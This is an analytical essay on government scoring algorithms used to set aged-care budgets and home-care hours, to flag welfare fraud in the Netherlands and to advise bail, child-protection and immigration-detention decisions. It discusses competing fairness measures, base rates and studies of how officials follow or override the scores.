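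None of these figures is an error rate. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so 989 review requests would be a small share of a normal year's assessments. But people have little reason to request a review that cannot help them. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, writes in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* that a reviewer, or even a tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system again determines the result.

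The most thorough official examination came from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. In a report of 26 October 2026, summarised in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they thought clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell how answers became classifications. The department had also not complied with two Robodebt royal commission recommendations, one on explaining and reviewing automated decisions and the other on having a body audit them.

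The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, and said the 2024–25 assessments had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials had already admitted that they consulted nobody on the final algorithm and had not audited it. The Ombudsman did not test whether the classifications were clinically right, so nobody has yet published how often the tool is wrong. The department released information about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

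The government has been slow to make concessions. It opposed a bill to restore the override, but the Senate passed it. The minister, Sam Rae, then promised some form of human oversight, as Egan (2026) reported in July in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. The bill had not changed the law by the time of the Ombudsman's report. The department has also let assessors reopen and amend finished assessments, which specialists quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* regard as a workaround. Assessors can now correct a wrong answer, but if the answers are accurate and the level is still too low, they can raise it only by recording something untrue.

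The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year. In an interim report in November 2026, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool, after finding that its scoring delayed care and pushed people into hospitals and residential homes too early (summarised in Yesil (2026), *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

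### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas had made a similar change in 2016. Its Department of Human Services pays for carers who help disabled and older people on low incomes to wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. Under the new system they still visited and asked more than 200 questions, but a program used some of the answers to sort people into about two dozen groups, each with a set number of hours. State officials said the new system was fairer, because different nurses had given different hours to people with similar needs.

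Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with most physical tasks, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse could not change the figure. Dobbs and others sued, and the case revealed that the contractor's software mishandled cerebral palsy, giving some people too few hours. In 2018 a state judge stopped the department from using the system because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. The ruling did not settle whether the formula, correctly programmed, would have allocated hours better than the nurses did.

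### How well the case for formulas holds up

Defenders of the Australian tool make much the same argument as the officials in Arkansas. The department says that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and equitably. HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026) covers a radio interview in which Rae said, "We need our assessment system to be fair, we need it to be efficient". He credited the reform with cutting waits for an assessment from as much as ten months to under one. He also said that 4 billion dollars the old system had allocated to people who did not spend it could now go to others in need.

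The shorter waits are a good argument for using a single questionnaire, but not for making its result binding, because an assessor who is allowed to correct the result can fill in the form just as quickly. The unspent money may mean that the old assessments were too generous, or that some people couldn't find a carer to hire.

Consistency is harder to achieve than defenders suggest, because the formula depends on what people enter. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae told parliament the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has attributed wrong results to assessors' input. If so, two assessors who describe the same person differently can still produce different budgets.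 In England, the formula itself caused unequal treatment. It kept standards steady from year to year but gave equally good pupils different grades because of the schools they attended.

Cost control is the better argument for a binding result. Assessors meet the applicant but not the other people waiting, so they may well be generous, as teachers in England were when they could set grades freely. The Senate's bill would let assessors correct a result only where the tool had underestimated somebody's needs or priority, so every override would raise costs or move one person ahead of others.

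But a government can limit overrides without abolishing them. The Ombudsman would let delegates, who are a step removed from the client, override a result only if it is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. A department could also give each office a fixed number of overrides. Caseworkers in Pokharel and colleagues' model had a similar limit, so they had to save their overrides for the cases where overriding did the most good.

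Yesil objects that an override does not fix the scoring that made it necessary. That is true, but the department could use a record of overrides to find scoring errors. If nurses in Arkansas had been able to correct the hours of care and had kept doing so for people with cerebral palsy, the department could have found the programming mistake without a lawsuit.

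## Risk scores that select people for investigation

A risk score for fraud control selects people for an official to investigate, and the official decides what happens to them. It therefore decides less than Ofqual's formula, which set pupils' grades, or the Australian tool, which sets older people's care budgets. Agencies need some way to select people because they cannot investigate everyone. But an investigation can do harm even when officials find nothing wrong. Welfare investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced, and benefit payments may arrive late in the meantime.

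### How past investigations become a score

To build a score, an agency takes the files of people it has already investigated and labels each one by whether the investigation found a problem. A program then searches for traits that were more common in the files with problems. It scores each new claim higher the more it resembles those files. The agency investigates every claim above a cut-off, or starts with the highest scores and works down.

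Overpayments are not always fraud, as Michigan's reviews showed, so a "fraud" score trained on them may estimate the chance of any error. The training labels also cover only people whom someone chose to investigate.

If an agency checks one group more than another, the effect on a program trained on the results depends on what the program counts. Critics often warn that it will rate the more heavily checked group as riskier. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, 20 of whom have made a false claim. Inspectors check 300 people at random in the north and 100 in the south, and find about 6 false claims in the north and 2 in the south. The north has three times as many known offenders, but in both districts 2 per cent of checks found a false claim. A program trained only on investigated files uses the rate per check, so extra checking alone does not bias it.

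If northern inspectors record a missing document as a violation and southern ones let it go, a program trained on their records will rate northerners as riskier than they are. If officials instead investigate northerners on flimsy grounds, more of those checks will find nothing, and the program will rate northerners as safer.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch government repays working or studying parents part of what they spend on childcare, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so parents can end up owing money. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the benefit, introduced what they called the risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs it from official documents. The model used several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points, and an applicant's score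 was the total. Its developers built the model by comparing correct and incorrect past applications, and part of it kept adjusting to new results without a programmer's involvement.

The system approved low-scoring applications automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to an official for review, and the authorities suspended the parents' payments. The official could label an application fraudulent but wasn't told why it had scored high. If the official had known that the cause was a sudden jump in childcare hours, for example, they could have checked the hours. Without a reason, the official didn't know what to check and could keep searching until they found something suspicious. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer.

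One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher scores. Citizenship did not affect entitlement, because any parent living legally in the country could qualify. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since citizenship affected the score.

That input would not have singled out Dutch citizens with a second nationality, but the tax authorities had records of second nationalities too. They should have deleted these records in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The Dutch data protection authority called the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax office 2.75 million euros. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined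 €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports a second, larger fine for a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, which covered more than childcare.

Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

### What the recovery rules added

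The score affected which parents the authorities examined, but other rules determined how much a mistake would cost them. The authorities could reclaim the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share. If a parent labelled as a fraudster had to repay more than 3,000 euros, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent pay in instalments. Low-income families often owed the most because they had received the largest benefits.

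Suppose two mothers each received 12,000 euros and forgot to sign the contract. The model flags the one who is not a Dutch citizen. She has to repay the full amount, while nobody checks the other mother's file. Taking citizenship out of the model might have changed which of them was ruined, but not the size of the debt. Under a milder law, she would only have had to sign a form. The selection would still have been discriminatory and the suspended payments would still have hurt her, but she would not have lost her home.

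Officials had a further reason to be harsh, because the new detection methods had to recover enough money to cover their costs. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, which brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, writes that the extent of the model's role "remains unclear". Nearly 70,000 people have registered for redress as potential victims, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. That figure covers everyone who believes the authorities wronged them over the benefit, so it is not a count of the model's errors.

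### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

Amsterdam started designing its own score, Smart Check, in 2019, and tried to avoid the mistakes of earlier Dutch systems. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

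The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that shows staff how much each feature adds to a score, because reviewers at the tax office had lacked that information. An application that scored above 0.56 went for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checks whether the case merits investigation, a second investigates, and a third, from a different department, makes the decision.

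Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. It then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine those flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. The city shared its code with the journalists and ran their tests on its data. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the model had not prevented this, because other features can vary with it.

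The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. This may help explain the program's bias. If caseworkers had sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and a program trained on them would have underrated the risk from Dutch applicants. This explanation fits the figures, but the published analyses do not test it.

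To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training file counted. They made files with a problem count for more if they belonged to Western nationals and for less if they belonged to non-Western nationals, and did the reverse for files without a problem. This weakened the link in the data between problems and any feature associated with non-Western nationality. On the old applications, the two groups now had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct, grew wider.

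The city then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023 (from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or April to July according to the city's register). The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that merited it. The bias had also reversed, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Lighthouse could not establish why, but a correction fitted to one year's applicants may not suit the next year's. It is also unclear how the model compared with caseworkers on the same applications, because Lighthouse writes that the model had fully replaced caseworkers' screening, while the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside it.

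The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to give up the experiment, arguing that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

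### Why fair by one measure is unfair by another

The table shows the model's results for the two groups before the reweighting. Lighthouse Reports published the first four rows, and the last is calculated from them.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the blameless (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
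| Blameless, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Merited investigation (base rate) | About 47% | About 60% |

Blameless applicants had a 26 per cent chance of being flagged if they were Dutch and a 44 per cent chance if they were not. By that measure, the model was biased against foreigners. But a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged were blameless, so by the false discovery rate it was biased against the Dutch.

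The city could not have fixed both by better engineering alone. In any group, the number of wrong flags for each right one is:

wrong flags ÷ right flags = (blameless people ÷ people who merit investigation) × (false positive rate ÷ share of real problems caught)

If the engineers gave both groups the rates that Dutch applicants had, the model would flag 26 per cent of blameless applicants and catch 44 per cent of those with real problems. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would make 209 correct flags and 137 wrong ones, so about 40 per cent of its flags would be wrong. A group of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants includes more people with real problems and fewer blameless ones, so the model would make 265 correct flags and 104 wrong ones, and 28 per cent would be wrong. The gap between the groups' false discovery rates (the share of flags that are wrong) would grow from 6 percentage points to 11.

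The engineers could close that gap too, but the model would then catch 27 per cent of the real problems among non-Dutch applicants and 44 per cent among Dutch applicants, which is a third inequality. The conflict disappears only if real problems are equally common in both groups or the model never flags a blameless person.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the figures in the second row of the table, so that the same share of each group would be wrongly investigated. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. But the measure it chose also depends on the base rate, so equalising it could still produce a result that blameless non-Dutch applicants might reasonably call unfair. If 13.70 per cent of each group had been wrongly flagged, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a blameless Dutch applicant.

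The base rates are also open to doubt. The city admitted that its labels involved subjective interpretation. If investigators judged foreigners more strictly, that strictness caused part of the difference between 47 and 60 per cent, and none of these measures would reveal it.

Choosing between the measures means deciding whose interests come first, and Moor would never delegate that kind of decision to a computer. Amsterdam's officials made the choice themselves and wrote down their reasons. The elected city council had little part in it, because its members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

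### When few applications merit investigation

More than half of the files used to train Smart Check had merited investigation, but Amsterdam's caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. If 70 of every 1,000 applications merit investigation, a model that catches 44 per cent of them and wrongly flags 26 per cent of the rest, as Smart Check did for Dutch applicants, would flag about 31 applications correctly and 242 wrongly.

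| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merits investigation | 31 | 39 | 70 |
| Does not | 242 | 688 | 930 |
| Total | 273 | 727 | 1,000 |

About 89 per cent of the flags are wrong, although the model distinguishes the two kinds of application exactly as well as it did when 40 per cent were wrong. If an official picked 273 applications at random instead, about 19 would merit investigation, so the model finds 12 more. These figures are illustrative. Nobody measured the true base rate in Amsterdam, and the pilot's flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

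The same difference affects the cut-off. A score of 0.56 may mean a 56 per cent chance of a problem among files of which half have one. If only 7 per cent have one and nothing else has changed, the same score corresponds to a chance of about 9 per cent, because the odds of 56 to 44 have to be multiplied by 7/93. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off in the pilot was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. That would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

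### Rotterdam's welfare model and Britain's visa tool

Rotterdam took far less care. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those ranked highest. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It scored each person using 500 decision trees, which are chains of up to nine yes-or-no questions. Each tree corrected errors left by the ones before it.

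Rotterdam's model was only 50 per cent better than picking people at random, according to the city's own evaluation. If random checks found a problem in 10 cases out of 100, checks on people the model picked would find a problem in 15 out of 100. Lighthouse Reports tested how the inputs affected the scores by comparing results from two copies of the data, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other. The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch. The journalists had no data on which groups had actually broken the rules, so they could not calculate false positive rates like Amsterdam's. Rotterdam's code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. The city suspended the model in 2021 because, it says, internal assessments had found a bias it could not remove.

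From 2015 Britain's Home Office used a simpler tool, which sorted visa applications into green, amber and red, partly by nationality. Officials still decided each case, but gave the red ones more scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court. They argued that it was discriminatory and that it reinforced its own results, because refusals counted against a nationality and so made red ratings and further refusals more likely.

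This feedback loop is more dangerous than extra checking, because an official who knows that a visa application is rated red also makes the decision that later counts as evidence. If an honest applicant were refused on suspicion, the refusal would count against the applicant's country. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court hearing, and promised a redesign without accepting the allegations.

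### A ban, a caseworker or a lottery

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that governments should stop using risk profiles in social security, policing and migration altogether, whether they derive the profiles from data or write the rules by hand. A Dutch court had already banned one national fraud-detection system, SyRI. Amnesty objects even to well-designed profiles, because discrimination affects where people live, what work they get and how often officials have dealt with them. Almost any useful input therefore partly reflects discrimination, and removing nationality or postcode doesn't change that for the other inputs. Amnesty also argues that fairness corrections only spread the wrongful suspicion more evenly, and that human review comes too late because the agency has already treated the person as a suspect.

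Defenders reply that people were already choosing suspects badly before the software arrived. When Amsterdam shelved Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told Pulitzer Center that this was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents. The question is a good one, and without the project the city might never have measured its caseworkers' bias. But that bias is as much a reason to correct the caseworkers as to replace them, and Smart Check did not achieve its aim of doing better than they did.

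Amnesty International also maintains that profiles do not work. Its best evidence on fraud comes from systems like Rotterdam's, but one of its own examples weakens the argument. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a profile to look for students who claimed the grant for living away from home while living with their parents. Checks based on the profile found violations in 28 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 per cent for random checks. Amnesty answers that more than 60 per cent of the profiled students had done nothing wrong, and that almost any targeted selection will beat a random one when an offence is rare. The second point is mistaken, because a profile based on traits unrelated to the offence will do no better than chance, however rare the offence is.

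At those rates, DUO would have to make about 2,700 random checks to find 100 violations, about 2,600 of them on innocent students. With the profile, it would need between about 260 and 360 checks, at most 260 of them on innocent students. Using the profile therefore means checking far fewer people for each violation found. But it does not select students evenly, and the Dutch data protection authority found DUO's use of it discriminatory in 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The comparison may also overstate the profile's accuracy, if investigators looked harder at students they knew it had selected.

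Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that advises the government, thinks agencies can use random samples to test a profile one criterion at a time. When it did this for DUO, it found no statistical support for two of the three criteria, age and type of education. The third, living close to one's parents, did predict violations, but it was so closely linked to migration background that the auditors judged it unsuitable too. Amnesty International objects that a random sample removes only the bias in who gets checked, and that a correlation found in one does not explain why an individual student would cheat. Both points are true, but DUO could have used the same test to discover that two of its criteria lacked statistical support before it sent out any investigators.

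Amnesty would rather use random selection to choose whom to investigate than to test profiles. A lottery gives everybody the same chance, so nobody becomes a suspect because of the group they belong to. It also gives the agency an estimate of the base rate, which Amsterdam lacked. The drawback is that innocent people get checked, as the 2,600 students were. That is easier to accept if a check means sending in a rental contract than if it means a home visit. An agency that could not justify random home visits should at least ask why it is willing to make them based on a score that is usually wrong.

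In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism recommended halting data-driven profiling until safeguards are in place, though it admitted this would seriously affect the agencies that rely on it (NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026)). Choosing whom to investigate by lottery would remove bias only from that choice. Investigators could still treat Dutch and foreign applicants differently once they opened a file, and Amsterdam has several times postponed its promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

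## Risk scores given to judges, caseworkers and immigration officers

In bail courts, child-protection offices and immigration detention, officials receive a risk score as advice on a case they are already handling, whereas fraud scores are used to select which cases officials open. These advisory scores belong at level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer suggests one option and a person can accept or reject it. Officials formally keep all the judgement, but how much they keep in practice depends on how they use the advice and who can change the formula behind it.

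### From a criminal record to a recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often takes only minutes to decide how the person will await trial. The judge can release them on a promise to return, or can demand cash bail, in which case people who cannot pay stay in jail. The judge has to weigh the risk that the person will miss court and the risk that they will commit a crime before trial.

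The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores defendants' risk using nine factors concerning age and criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that the PSA's developers derived the points for each factor from a dataset of 750,000 observations. The points produce a score of one to six for missing court, another of one to six for a new crime, and a yes or no for a new violent crime.

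The first formula's three scores are predictions, and a second formula turns them into a recommendation for or against cash bail. As Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the second formula also takes in local matters such as a county's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate. It therefore contains a choice about how much risk justifies demanding money, and two counties can give the same person identical scores and opposite recommendations.

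COMPAS, a commercial tool that makes similar predictions, is harder to inspect because the company that sells it publishes little about how it works. Albright describes it as a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, cites reconstructions that suggest it is closer to a simple weighted sum. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. The company replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both statements can be true if the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, for the same reason that Amsterdam's measures of fairness conflicted.

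Neither tool predicts especially well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including these two, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Roughly, given one defendant who went on to misbehave and one who didn't, the tool gives the first a higher score 64 to 73 per cent of the time.

### What a jailed person would have done

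Court records can't show whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, seven of whom miss court, and jails the other 30. The records would be the same whether all 30 would have missed court, in which case the judge chose very well, or none would have, in which case the judge jailed 30 people needlessly.

A judge's decisions determine which cases have an outcome that can be observed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Amsterdam's version of it was milder because the city could have checked a random sample of the applications it had not flagged, whereas no court will release a random sample of the people it thinks are dangerous.

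People who were jailed might have behaved differently, if released, from people who were released with the same score, because the judge may have noticed something the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. To avoid assuming that the two groups are alike, the two best-known studies of bail tools use random or near-random assignment. One randomised which cases came with a score, and the other relied on a city's near-random assignment of defendants to judges.

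### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave judges the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly selected half of bail hearings. They calculated the recommendation in the other hearings too, but the judge did not see it. Their interim data cover 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
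| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often. They demanded cash bail at almost the same rate as before, so the advice slightly changed who had to pay.

To find out whether the decisions had improved, the researchers needed to know how many people had faced cash bail unnecessarily. They couldn't count them, but they could compare the two groups. The cases had been divided at random, so each group contained about the same number of people who would have behaved well if released without bail, say X in every 1,000. If judges without the PSA released 600 of these people without bail and judges with it released 620, then the PSA spared 20 people in every 1,000 from unnecessary cash bail, whatever X was.

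The trial found no significant difference between the number of mistakes judges made with the PSA and without it. The tool did not decide any hearings alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results for that comparison. Even so, the tool alone would have done worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and more often for people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

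### Judges who override a better predictor

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that had built its own risk tool and tested it on local defendants. The city's judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

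The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how many would have misbehaved if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. This is fairer to a lenient judge, who accepts more risk but may rank defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm.

Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so their behaviour was unknown. But defendants were assigned to the city's judges almost at random, so judges who differed in leniency received similar mixes of defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everybody with a low score. The researchers worked out how misconduct varied with judges' leniency, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released all of these people. Without the near-random assignment, their data would have been compatible with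 anything from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points.

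The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing about a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether someone could afford bail. They were also less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the study covers only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people, too few to build a profile for recruiting judges.

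The 90 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that judges were trying only to prevent missed hearings and new arrests. The law in that city limits them to those aims, and the results were similar when the researchers counted different kinds of misconduct. But a judge who released a single parent despite a high score would count as a bad predictor, even if the judge had understood the risk and accepted it.

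### How both findings can hold

Dane County's tool did worse than the judges, while the mid-Atlantic city's tool did better than most of the judges there. Differences between the tools and between the judges may fully explain this. But the studies also addressed different questions, so the same algorithm could have produced both results.

Take 100 invented defendants, 20 of whom would miss court if released without bail.

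| | Cash bail | Bail was unnecessary | Released and missed court | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Algorithm, with the judge's bail rate | 25 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Algorithm, with its own cut-off | 36 | 21 | 5 | 26 |

Angelova and colleagues tested how well this algorithm ranks people by risk. It does this better than the judge, so it makes fewer errors when both demand bail from the same number of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's recommendations, which also depend on its official cut-off, and found them harsher than the judges' decisions. The cut-off is so strict that following the recommendations leads the county to make more errors than the judge would.

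A county could loosen the cut-off without changing the prediction, but a county that considered missed hearings much worse than unnecessary bail would keep the strict cut-off.

The null result in Dane County is also consistent with judges overriding the recommendation in the wrong cases. Judges there departed from it in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it, and even a good recommendation can't improve decisions if judges override it when it would have helped.

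### Advice that takes some of the blame

Albright found that a recommendation can change a judge's decisions even if it gives the judge no new information. Kentucky's judges already had a risk score for each defendant when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from anyone whose score was low or moderate. Scores up to 5 were low, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Defendants with 13 points posed nearly the same risk as those with 14, but after June 2011 the state recommended leniency only for the first group.

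Lenient decisions rose by about half for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of the rise came from the new policy's requirement that judges consider the score, which they had previously used in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. The recommendation even had an effect for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low scores judges would almost certainly have expected.

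Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public blames the judge, but some of that blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation if the state had recommended the release. The evidence fits this explanation, but judges may also have followed the recommendation because they took it to be what the state wanted.

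Judges' behaviour around elections offers some support for the blame theory. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards they went back to normal, and misconduct had hardly changed. A judge who can point to a recommendation may not feel responsible for the decision, though Moor thought people remain responsible for what they delegate.

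Despite these effects on individual decisions, the tools' overall effect has been small. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed them. This is consistent with Albright, because dropping cash bail frees only defendants who could not have paid it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. An analysis of 22 studies found small falls in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

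The possible gains are far larger in theory. In one simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a machine-learning model cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent, by making better choices about whom to release. Courts would get those gains only if judges followed the model. In Virginia, judges used the state's risk tool less over time, and when they departed from its advice, black defendants tended to receive longer sentences.

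### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what officials do when a score is wrong. When someone phones the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, a program has given most reports a score from 1 to 20. It uses records from welfare, criminal justice and health services to predict whether each child will be removed from home or reported again, and shows the highest score for any child in the report. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

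For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros instead of facts about a family's history, so the program calculated some scores from wrong data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores, compared them with those the screeners had seen, and found that most of the errors were small.

Screeners took the program into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among reports that deserved the highest warning, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

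The caseworkers did not follow the displayed score blindly either. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. The results supported their decisions, as more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

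Screeners were less good at resisting scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, overstated scores made little difference to what they did. But when the program wrongly showed the highest warning, they still investigated 57 per cent of the families, sending a social worker to the home to ask whether the children were safe. The rate for all families with that warning was 66 per cent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still hear the call and look up the original records, and that many had learned the job without a score. If so, the screeners need not have noticed that any score was wrong. They may have read about a family's troubled history and judged the report serious, as they would have anyway. Marta's caseworker sees only an income figure and would have had no such records to judge from.

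### How a detention tool stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) holds people while it tries to deport them. In July 2012 it began piloting the Risk Classification Assessment, partly to reduce detention by reserving it for people likely to flee or endanger the public. The tool was in use nationwide by the end of January 2013. It rates each risk as low, medium or high. At first it could recommend release, detention with the chance of release on bond (a money deposit), detention without bond, or leaving the choice to a supervisor. An officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

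Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, counted 19 changes to the formula between 2012 and 2016. The table shows the final decisions in their national data, which include people the law required ICE to detain regardless of their risk.

| Period | Formula | Detained without bond | Detained with bond | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to December 2013 | Original | 73.2% | 16.4% | 10.4% |
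| January 2014 to February 2015 | Adjusted to match officers' decisions | 77.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| February 2015 to October 2016 | No longer recommended bond | 91.5% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

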